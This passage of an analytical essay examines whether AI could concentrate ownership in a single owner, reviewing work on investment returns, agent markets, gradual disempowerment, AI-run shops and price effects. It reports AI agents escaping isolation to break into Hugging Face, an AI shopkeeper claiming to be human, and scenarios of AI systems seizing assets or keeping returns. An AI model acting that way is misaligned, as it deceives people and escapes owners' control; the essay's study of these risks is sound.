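Attitudes to risk also affect how fast wealth grows. An investment that doubles in half of all years and loses half its value in the others returns 25% a year on average. But an investor who puts all her money into it is back where she started after one good year and one bad one. If she instead keeps half her money in cash and rebalances every year, a good year multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a bad one by 0.75, so she gains 12.5% over the two years, or about 6% a year. An investor following the Kelly rule chooses the split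 that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which here is half and half.

Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly all the wealth, given enough time. They conclude that only a high, progressive and internationally coordinated tax on capital could reliably prevent extreme inequality.

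### From a wealthy class to one owner

If two Kelly investors, who bet to maximize long-run growth, save the same share and have the same opportunities, the ratio of their wealth never changes. Saving and sensible risk-taking might therefore leave a small class owning the world, but for one owner to end up with the rest of that class's wealth, the largest fortune has to keep growing faster than the second largest.

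Economies of scale in investing could concentrate ownership. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel write that if larger pools of capital earn higher returns, it is efficient for people to hand their capital to a few investors in exchange for a share of the profits. They expect such an economy to end in complete concentration "in the limit", even if the state taxed consumption at a flat rate and paid out the revenue equally to everyone.

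Suppose one fortune is twice as large as another. The smaller grows at 20% a year, and the larger earns an extra percentage point for every doubling of the ratio between them, so it starts at 21%. The ratio reaches 100 to 1 after about 160 years and 10,000 to 1 only about 60 years later. But if scale stops helping, for example once an investor can afford the best analysts and a stake in any private company, all fortunes above that size earn the same return, and wealth concentrates in a group of owners rather than one. We can't infer from the higher returns of large university endowments whether a $2 trillion fortune would outperform a $1 trillion one.

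Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a reason why having more capital might keep improving returns. They argue that when AI lets anyone extract the value from public information, knowing something no longer gives an investor much of an advantage. If thousands of people can work out from published research how to make a better battery, the profit goes to whoever can pay for the factory. Investors would therefore pool their capital and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it, and the higher returns would attract still more capital. They call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold the financial, informational and market power. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies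 over how that information is used.

Vincent and his co-authors offer no model or measurements of this feedback loop. They acknowledge that economists have not settled when large funds outperform small ones, but predict that AI will give large funds the advantage. Their claim that concentration has no natural limit assumes that any two market actors are worth more combined than apart. But an investor with $1 trillion has no obvious advantage over one with $100 billion in building a $10 billion battery factory.

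A related argument concerns the size of firms. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and lets headquarters process far more of it.

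They model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only a manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, the business does better when she owns her café, because she then has more reason to learn. If headquarters can acquire that knowledge, owning all the cafés lets it coordinate them. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

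N is the number of cafés, and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ measures how much coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value a manager could obtain without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 for the formula to favor central ownership if headquarters can process information from only 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. Central ownership can be better even when λ is below the threshold, so the formula probably understates the case for it.

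Some evidence suggests that information technology already favours large firms. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers raised their share of the sector from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, but they caution that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI. Firms may still face limits to growth, because some knowledge may remain hard to record, long-distance communication takes time, and competition law can block mergers.

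The model assumes one headquarters from the start. It explains why a company might take control away from its branches, but not why one company would outlast all the others. It also concerns control more than personal wealth, since a company that ran every café in the world could still have millions of shareholders.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, describes a more extreme case, in which everyone gives their savings to the same powerful AI and asks for the highest return. Some agents choose better ideas early and use the profits to enter businesses that newcomers cannot afford, such as chip manufacturing. Human companies often become sloppy as they grow, but an AI agent could copy itself to manage each new business. The fastest-growing company would therefore buy or merge with the rest until only one remained.

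Even this company would belong to many people, though some would own far more than others. One commenter on the post expected the small shareholders to lose out eventually, because the large ones could influence laws, charge monopoly prices or use force. A person with 1% of such a company would be immensely rich on paper, but someone with 51% of the votes could decide whether it paid a dividend.

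### Whether equally good advisers would freeze shares

The same assumption, that everyone has access to equally good AI, can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a response to the No Set Gauge blog essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, argues that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. Someone with 1% of the world's wealth would still have 1% after total wealth had grown a thousandfold. This would stop people from rising by working or starting a company, but it would also stop any one owner from buying out everyone else. The world has about 3,000 billionaires, so freezing their shares would leave thousands of very rich owners.

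On this view, ownership depends on who is rich just before the transition, when shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude. The developers might not gain the most. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from the railways went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, not to the railways' owners. Astral Codex Ten mentions IBM and Yahoo, which did not become the big winners from computers and the internet. The post suggests that even the chip designer Nvidia could become replaceable once AI can do its intellectual work, so its shareholders would eventually want to switch to physical capital. Owners of digital wealth might therefore have to convert it just to stay as rich relative to others.

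Even with equal advice, people's wealth can grow unequally because they can spend different amounts. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the state pays everyone $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the payment has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spends it all has only the next payment. Inheritance can reduce concentration by dividing fortunes. If a fortune passes to four children, and each leaves their share to four more, it is split sixteen ways after two generations. But an heir with only one child, or a family that uses a trust, can avoid this division.

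Trammell and Patel agree that investing talent would eventually stop mattering, but they expect only people with the same budget to get the same advice. An owner who spends 0.1% of a $1 trillion fortune on analysis each year spends $1 billion, while someone with $100,000 who spends the same percentage spends $100. If spending more leads to better investments, the richer owner's share of total wealth rises. Small savers could keep up by pooling their money in a fund, provided that the fund has access to the same investments and its fees don't cancel out the benefit. Whether shares of wealth stay fixed therefore depends a good deal on the investments and fees that financial markets offer small investors.

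Luck could also concentrate wealth among people who save and invest equally well. Suppose a million people start with the same amount and have the same expected return, but each holds a different investment that typically moves about 30% a year above or below its trend. After 25 years, the luckiest 1% would hold about 20% of the wealth. After a century they would hold about 75%, though the single luckiest person would typically hold only around 2%. If everyone held the same diversified fund instead, each person's share of the wealth would not change. Luck is more likely to produce one dominant owner if early winnings also bring higher returns later, as they do in the LessWrong post.

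The post adds that the leading AI developers will have the most powerful systems before anyone else. This head start could matter even if everyone earned the same return afterwards. At Astral Codex Ten's hypothetical growth rate of a thousandfold a year, an owner who started six months early would multiply her wealth about 32 times before the others began. If she started with 1% of all wealth, she would then have about 24%, and equal returns from then on would preserve that share. At 25% a year, the same head start would raise her share from 1% to about 1.1%.

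## The view that AI-run markets would take over assets without anyone deciding it

The company Davidson describes and the wealthy families Trammell and Patel describe get ahead because they set out to own more. Other writers think assets could change hands without anyone aiming for that. In their scenarios, AI systems trade with one another, and one firm after another hands its decisions to them because that is cheaper. Eventually, people no longer direct much of the economy they nominally own. One person or company might collect the gains, or the AI systems might come to effectively own the assets without legal title.

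### Agent markets and their permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent markets by how they start and how permeable they are. Someone can set up a market intentionally, for example to test agents before they handle customers' money. A market can also emerge by accident when many people adopt agents that then deal with one another. Either kind can be sealed off from the human economy or permeable to it.

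Tomašev and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect an accidental and highly permeable market unless something changes. Developers are already building agents for many kinds of work, along with common protocols that let agents communicate and use outside tools. No single actor decides how permeable the market becomes. If one payment company refused to let agents spend dollars, for example, its customers could switch to another. Sealing the market would therefore take coordination among many firms and governments. Without that coordination, the agents would in practice participate in the human economy.

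A fully sealed market would prevent crises from spreading, but it would be useless. An agent that books hotel rooms has to pay hotels, and one that plans experiments needs materials and laboratory time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents, with some human oversight when it is exchanged for ordinary money. They compare the risk of a crisis spreading to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have attributed to automated trading.

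### From a trade between agents to a power station

AI-run markets' takeover of real assets could begin with something as small as a holiday booking. In an example from the DeepMind paper, two people's assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One gives way in exchange for agent currency, which it can spend on a request its user cares about more. Both users may be better off, and neither has any reason to consider who will end up owning real assets such as power stations.

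Over many such trades, the owners of the best agents would build up balances. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They add that agents can negotiate far more often than people, so small advantages could accumulate.

Anthropic tested this in an internal market for real goods. Its *Project Deal* describes how Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and their negotiating style. A custom agent then bargained for each person on Slack. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterwards to exchange the items, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, but only one determined the actual exchanges. In two versions, it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5, then its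 most advanced model, or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

Sellers whose agents used Opus earned $2.68 more per item on average than those with a weaker model, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal of about $22. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so they would have had little reason to change agents. But the experiment involved only 69 employees of one company trading inexpensive goods, and it did not test whether participants with the better model could use their gains to increase their advantage.

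An owner with a large balance could exchange it for computing power, run more agents and earn more in the market. If the market is permeable enough, she could also exchange the balance for dollars and buy a power station.

Even a large trading advantage would not by itself let one owner buy much of the world's physical capital. Suppose agents handle $11 trillion of trade a year, a tenth of world GDP. If her agents take part in half of it and gain an extra 2% on each deal, she makes $110 billion a year. That is less than 0.03% of the world's physical capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion. To acquire much of it, she would have to reinvest her gains at better returns than everyone else for a long time, as in the slow concentration Trammell and Patel describe.

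A single owner is most likely to emerge while balances are building up. If one developer keeps the best agents for itself, it can get better terms in nearly every deal. If everyone can rent equally good agents, their bargaining advantages largely cancel out, and the gains are more likely to go to whoever charges for the agents, the computing power or access to the market. To take control, one owner would then need a monopoly on one of those. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, but they acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more effectively.

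Once nobody could redirect or withdraw the money an AI system manages, the AI would in effect own it. For example, a fund's directors might approve every purchase its AI proposes because they cannot judge the proposals and fear falling behind if they refuse. The investors would still have legal title, but the AI would have control. If the investors could replace the AI and take back their money, it would still be working for them, however much it traded.

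### Firms that sell only to other firms

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined how a whole economy might lose its connection to people. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. An automated fund then becomes the owner, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Each change is good for profits, and the economy still grows, but it no longer produces much that anyone wants.

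In the extreme case, such firms would form a closed loop. A mining-robot company buys steel and sells robots, while a steel company buys robots and sells steel. If each robot mined enough ore to make 1.2 new robots before it wore out, the number of robots would grow by 20% each generation, even if no person wanted more steel.

Alexander saw a problem with this, because the first companies have to sell to people and later ones supply those companies. Each therefore exists to meet some human demand. People also provide the original investment, which makes them "stockholders of last resort". A rich person could finance a closed loop of companies that served only each other, but would have little reason to, so Alexander thought such loops would arise only by accident.

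Alexander gave two reasons to think such accidents possible. Two bidding algorithms had once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million without anyone intending it. Small mismatches could also add up if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the final customer. If each layer kept 99% of what the customer wanted, for instance, only about 37% would be left at the end. Alexander said he did not know whether an entire economy could sustain itself in a loop. He also doubted that the future would look like this, because he expected superintelligent AI to transform the world before an economy could form around it.

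The steel and robot companies would also need land and electricity. Unless they already owned mines and power stations, they would have to sell something to outsiders to pay for these. So the loop would have to acquire real assets before it could run without people. Until then, shareholders who still had control could sell the companies or order them to pay dividends.

### Why people might give up control

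*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might not keep that control. It argues that economies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and workers receive around 60% of GDP as pay. A company that sells coffee needs farmers, drivers and baristas, as well as customers with money. If AI replaces the workers, people lose their main source of income and their power to strike, and their spending has less influence on what companies produce.

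Competition would lead managers to hand decisions to AI. If an AI chooses suppliers and investments better and faster than people can, a company that insists on human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and his co-authors add that companies can copy AI workers cheaply, and that governments regulate and tax human labour much more heavily than AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make companies more dependent on AI.

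Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people still become richer, perhaps through dividends or government payments, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Most economic activity might eventually be building computing infrastructure and running calculations that nobody understands. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even as total output grows.

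To outbid people, the AI systems need money that they can spend for their own purposes. If a data-centre company's AI outbids farmers for land and the company's shareholders collect the profit, ownership becomes more concentrated among people. The farmers lose their land whether the shareholders or the AI systems profit. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but they don't estimate how often or how soon this might happen.

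In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrived. For example, port workers who expected full automation could strike while the port still needed them. Kulveit and his co-authors partly anticipate this objection. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he offers as illustrations, so he gives good reason to expect conflict but not to expect the resistance to win.

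### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include AI ownership in an economic model. They suppose that production needs both physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and cognitive work S, which people or AI can do. In one version, output is

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

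Here α sets the weight of physical capital, and a negative θ makes capital and cognitive work gross complements. With α = 0.5 and θ = −1, physical capital receives S/(K + S) of all income, which is half when the two inputs are equal and 90% when there is nine times as much cognitive work as capital. Once AI can do every essential task, cognitive work becomes abundant relative to physical capital. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and AI software's share approaches zero. People and AI systems that earn their income from AI services must therefore buy physical capital to keep a large share of income.

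In the "dual human–TAI (transformative AI) economy", AI systems control the income from their own services and use it to accumulate physical capital. Managers might give them this control to increase profits and market share, or the AI systems might take it by force. They might hold the assets through legal personhood, through people acting on their behalf, or illegally. Growiec and his co-authors expect the AI-owned share of physical capital to approach 100% over time. Inequality among people might fall, because most of the growth would benefit neither rich nor poor people.

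They expect the human share to vanish because the human economy would grow slowly while the AI economy boomed. But they deliberately leave markets and people's preferences largely unspecified. If people could lease their machines to AI systems at the market rate, or own shares in AI-run firms, their capital might grow as fast as the AI systems' capital. The human share would then shrink only if the AI systems saved more or kept some of the returns on human-owned assets.

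A calculation shows how much those retained returns could matter. Suppose people own everything at first, total wealth grows at a rate r, and AI systems keep a fraction a of the returns on people's wealth. People's wealth then grows at r(1 − a), so by the time total wealth has grown M-fold, their share of it is M^(−a), whatever the value of r. After a thousandfold increase, people still own about 93% if the AI systems keep 1% of the returns, about 50% if they keep 10%, and about 3% if they keep half.

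If every AI system passes all its gains to its owner, *a* is zero, even if the systems make every business decision. Competition could also keep *a* low, because owners could switch to agents that kept less. People might therefore give up day-to-day management and still own nearly everything, as long as they could replace the agents. The danger would be much greater if one developer supplied all the agents, or if nobody could tell how much the agents kept.

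### When firms made only of agents could compete

An economy of AI-run firms can grow only if those firms do better than firms with people in them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models when this might happen and presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts. It distinguishes competence (skill at tasks such as coding and writing) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). Competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

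In their worked example, the size at which output per worker peaks is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c is the average coordination of the firm's members. The best size is 6 workers at c = 0.75, about 11 at 0.85 and about 57 at 0.97. If c exceeds 1, output per worker rises indefinitely as the firm grows. People are unlikely to reach this point because their attention is limited, much of their knowledge is hard to pass on, and they have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model might do better, since they share the same training and can pass on their complete working state.

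Human firms can survive competition from more competent agents. One example has two coordinators, six coders and six writers. Each coder and writer scores 9 in their own skill and 1 in the other. Together, these people can outperform agents that are better all-rounders than any one of them. When agents reach average human levels, all fourteen people stay employed, although the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. In another version, the agents score 4 in both skills, and an agent costs as much as a person could earn elsewhere. When the agents' coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made only of agents become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

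In the model, if agents' coordination exceeds 1, one giant AI firm ends up supplying any sufficiently large market, while human firms can survive in small ones. Supplying the whole market does not make the giant firm's owner rich, because a new firm could use the same AI at the same cost. Firms therefore only break even, and customers get the benefit through lower prices. To make its owner rich, the giant firm would need something competitors could not copy, such as exclusive use of the best AI model.

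Current agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks across benchmark workflows. They also cite work in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. AI has advanced a lot since then, but the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI. Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that large groups of agents can sometimes work together, but not that a company could rely on them to do its work.

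### What AI-run firms have done so far

The businesses that AI systems run today are tiny. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, first worked with Anthropic on a vending machine in Anthropic's offices, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Claudius initially lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Anthropic later gave Claudius customer-management software and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that loss-making weeks then largely disappeared.

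But an AI that makes money from ordinary customers may still lose it to people who trick it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and that it went bankrupt. In a permeable agent market, an agent this easy to trick would lose its owner's assets instead of accumulating more.

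Andon Labs then tried a harder business, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, another agent based on Claude, with instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices, interviewed job applicants, hired painters and applied for a loan. It estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The shop had already lost about $13,000 by then.

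Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last about six and a half months, although some of the losses may have been one-off opening costs. The shop was still losing money in September 2026.

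Luna's management was part of the problem. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and it posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten its own written policy and had to be reminded of it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busier start at the company's AI-run café in Stockholm, but a new café can attract curious customers without covering its rent and wages.

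Neither Claudius nor Luna owns itself. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, and its team handles personnel matters, such as paying workers when Luna cancels a shift. The founders plan to replace the model behind Luna whenever a better one comes out, and they expect a future model to make a profit. If one does, the profit will belong to Andon Labs, which can still replace the shop's manager at any time.

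## The view that prices and bottlenecks would stop digital wealth from buying up the economy

Digital wealth keeps its value only as long as people pay enough for digital output. Sceptics doubt that they would, because whatever becomes abundant becomes cheap. Trammell and Patel, who expect this problem to eventually stop applying to machines, illustrate it with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs another well earns more. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so their combined income shrinks and the gain goes to everyone who uses water.

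An AI company could be in the same position. Its models might do a hundred times as much work while people spent more of their money on land, electricity and steel, which the company's owner wants to control.

### How output can grow while its share of spending shrinks

Suppose people buy two kinds of output, digital (D) and physical (P), and the elasticity of substitution between them is a constant, s. Their relative price then depends on their relative quantity:

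p_D/p_P = c × (D/P)^(−1/s),

where c reflects how much buyers want each kind. Multiplying both sides by D/P gives the ratio of spending on the two:

(p_D × D)/(p_P × P) = c × (D/P)^((s − 1)/s).

If s is below 1, the exponent is negative, so digital output's share of spending falls as its quantity grows relative to physical output. The share rises if s is above 1.

Suppose digital output starts with 10% of all spending, so the ratio of digital to physical spending is 1 to 9, and its quantity then grows 100-fold relative to physical output. With s = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the spending ratio falls to 1 to 900.

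| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price of digital output | Digital share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 10,000-fold | About 0.1% |
| 1 | Falls 100-fold | 10% |
| 2 | Falls 10-fold | About 53% |

If one owner received everything people spent on digital output, and total spending stayed at $110 trillion a year, her income would start at $11 trillion. If her computers then did a hundred times as much work, her income would fall to about $120 billion with an elasticity of 0.5, or rise to about $58 trillion with an elasticity of 2. In the first case, the rest of the spending would go to people who own physical assets or make physical goods, so power stations would become more expensive as her income fell. Trammell and Patel call the first outcome the Baumol effect and the second the Jevons paradox.

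### What Nordhaus's tests found

The Yale economist Nordhaus wrote in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the economy "does not run on bits alone". He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which computing makes growth rise sharply, which his tests define as growth above 20% a year. Whether computing can raise growth that much depends on how easily information can replace other things in the economy.

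He separates consumption from production. If consumers readily switch from handicrafts to information goods, total growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector, but no higher. Production has a feedback loop, because computers help make more computers. If they can also easily replace labour, growth can rise without limit.

Even then, it may take a long time. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity improves by 10% a year. Growth became explosive only after about 70 years. Capital took nearly all income by the end, but wages were rising by 200% a year in year 80 because labour received a tiny share of an enormous total.

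Nordhaus compared prices and consumer spending in 89 American categories from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories, including telecommunications and internet services, were a partial exception because their combined share rose as their prices fell, but he found no consistent evidence that the lower prices caused the increase.

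For production, he looked for six signs of an approaching singularity in American data.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, on an uncertain side of it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
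| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | It did, though the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Unmeasured computing gains showing up in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity | Negative |

If the two positive trends continue, the singularity would be about a century or more away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years.

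The data end around 2015, when computers could do little of the work AI does now. The capital share is also a poor measure of digital wealth, because it includes income from housing, minerals and power stations, and would rise even if the owners of those assets were getting richer at the expense of AI companies. The make-up of the capital stock is a better measure, and it suggested that a digital takeover was more than a century away.

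### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, expects AI to transform the economy, but slowly. Making a phone takes design, manufacturing, marketing and many other steps, and a company that does most of them perfectly can still fail because it does one badly. Jones calls the steps that hold back the rest weak links, and notes that whoever supplies them earns high returns because they are scarce.

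With two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 between them, output is

Y = 1/(1/a + 1/b),

where a and b are the amounts of each task. If both are 1, output is 0.5. Raising a to 100 brings output to 0.99, and even an infinite a brings it only to 1. If a is engineering design and b is steelmaking, unlimited design can at most double what the economy produces.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the American economy on this idea. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because one review found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour. More recent studies estimate 0.4–0.7 for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

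Their other evidence comes from computers. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers account for a smaller share of business income than they did 25 years ago. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%.

That is a small fall for such a large increase in computing. If computing power has grown a thousandfold relative to everything else since 2000, the spending formula implies an elasticity of about 0.95. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have fallen to practically nothing. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because firms kept giving computers new tasks, which supported spending on them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. This estimate depends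 on a measure of past automation that they call "heroic" and that they got by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

An AI owner's share of income therefore depends on two opposing changes. Her share falls as the work AI already does gets cheaper, if that work is a gross complement to other work. But it tends to rise as AI takes over new kinds of work, because she can sell those too.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's projections, AI continues the past pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth in the model explodes around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. Neither projection covers who would own the machines.

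Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also estimates that infinite software would raise GDP by only 2%, because software is about 2% of GDP. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The 19% figure is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between inputs. If half of all inputs became unlimited and the other half stayed fixed, a constant-elasticity formula would give a gain of 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 but 100% at 0.5. The gain would be larger still if former office workers moved into physical jobs.

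### Work that people might keep

Labour could remain one of the scarce inputs. Trammell and Patel expect capital to replace it and take nearly all income. Brian Albrecht, writing on Economic Forces in January 2026, replies that capital's share of income could rise but stop at 60% or 80%. For labour's share to vanish, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must outgrow labour forever. An elasticity of substitution of 2 or even 10 would not meet the first condition.

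The second condition is that the return on capital never falls so low that people stop adding capital. In Albrecht's example, savers want 3% a year, and AI hardware loses 30% of its value annually, mostly because newer hardware is better. A machine must then earn 33% a year. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also raises the return they must earn because they become obsolete sooner.

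Obsolescence slows the growth of digital wealth less than the example suggests, because the progress that makes last year's chips obsolete also lets each dollar invested buy more computing. It may have a larger effect on who stays rich. At the example's rate, chips worth $100 billion lose about 83% of their value in five years, while land does not wear out. An owner of digital wealth therefore has to keep reinvesting to maintain her position relative to a landowner, who does not.

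In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will keep paying for human work because humans do it. He thinks listeners want podcasts by real people, mistakes included, and that cheap AI art will make human art more valuable. In his view, courtship alone could support a whole economy, because a standard robot-made gift won't impress a romantic partner. He also expects new occupations to appear, as they did while farming fell from 81% of American employment in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later.

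Thompson's evidence about AI itself is thin. He notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around people. That ranking could reflect the quality of early AI video as much as a lasting preference for humans.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes the related argument that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, spending will shift to a "relational sector" in which the human is part of what the customer is buying. Human-made goods also confer status because not everyone can have them. Trammell accepts part of this, although he expects new automated products to absorb most spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he writes that some goods are "human-intrinsic", so the fact that robots can do everything and outnumber workers does not by itself show that robot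 owners will out-earn workers. Imas asks the narrower question of what people in rich countries will buy as existing goods get cheaper.

Even if Thompson and Imas are right, human-made goods would protect people's incomes better than they would prevent concentration. If labour kept half of today's $110 trillion in world income, owners of capital would still receive $55 trillion a year, and one of them could receive most of it. Musicians and carers would earn wages, but they might have to buy their electricity and housing from a single supplier. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they satisfy every material desire, and it does if the owner can later change the terms on which people get what the robots produce.

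### Competition between AI suppliers

Competition can lower AI companies' income however easily digital goods substitute for physical ones. If several companies offer similar models, each has to cut its price or lose customers, and the customers keep most of the benefit. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use many companies' models. It reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, and that the leading models and companies change often.

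Still, customers do not choose models on price alone. Nagle and Yue (2025), also using OpenRouter data, found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens, the small units of text that models process, at about six times the price of open ones. OpenRouter accounted for less than 1% of the market, so large corporate customers may behave differently. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many apps use several models at once and that some new releases attract new users instead of taking them from rivals. He infers that developers may be able to keep some pricing power because their models suit different purposes.

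As with the railways, most of the profit might go to owners of complementary assets, such as electricity suppliers and makers of data-centre equipment. But Trammell and Patel note that a technology's developers usually do better than the average firm, so AI companies may still make large fortunes even if competition keeps them from taking most of the gains.

### How an owner might escape falling prices

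People who think one owner could still prevail argue, among other things, that robots would remove the physical bottleneck. In the derivation above, digital output grew 100-fold relative to physical output. If robots raised physical output 50-fold in the same period, that ratio would only double. With an elasticity of 0.5, the digital share of spending would then fall from 10% to about 5%, instead of to 0.1%. An owner who also made the robots would earn income from the physical side as well. How soon this could happen depends on how quickly robots can double in number.

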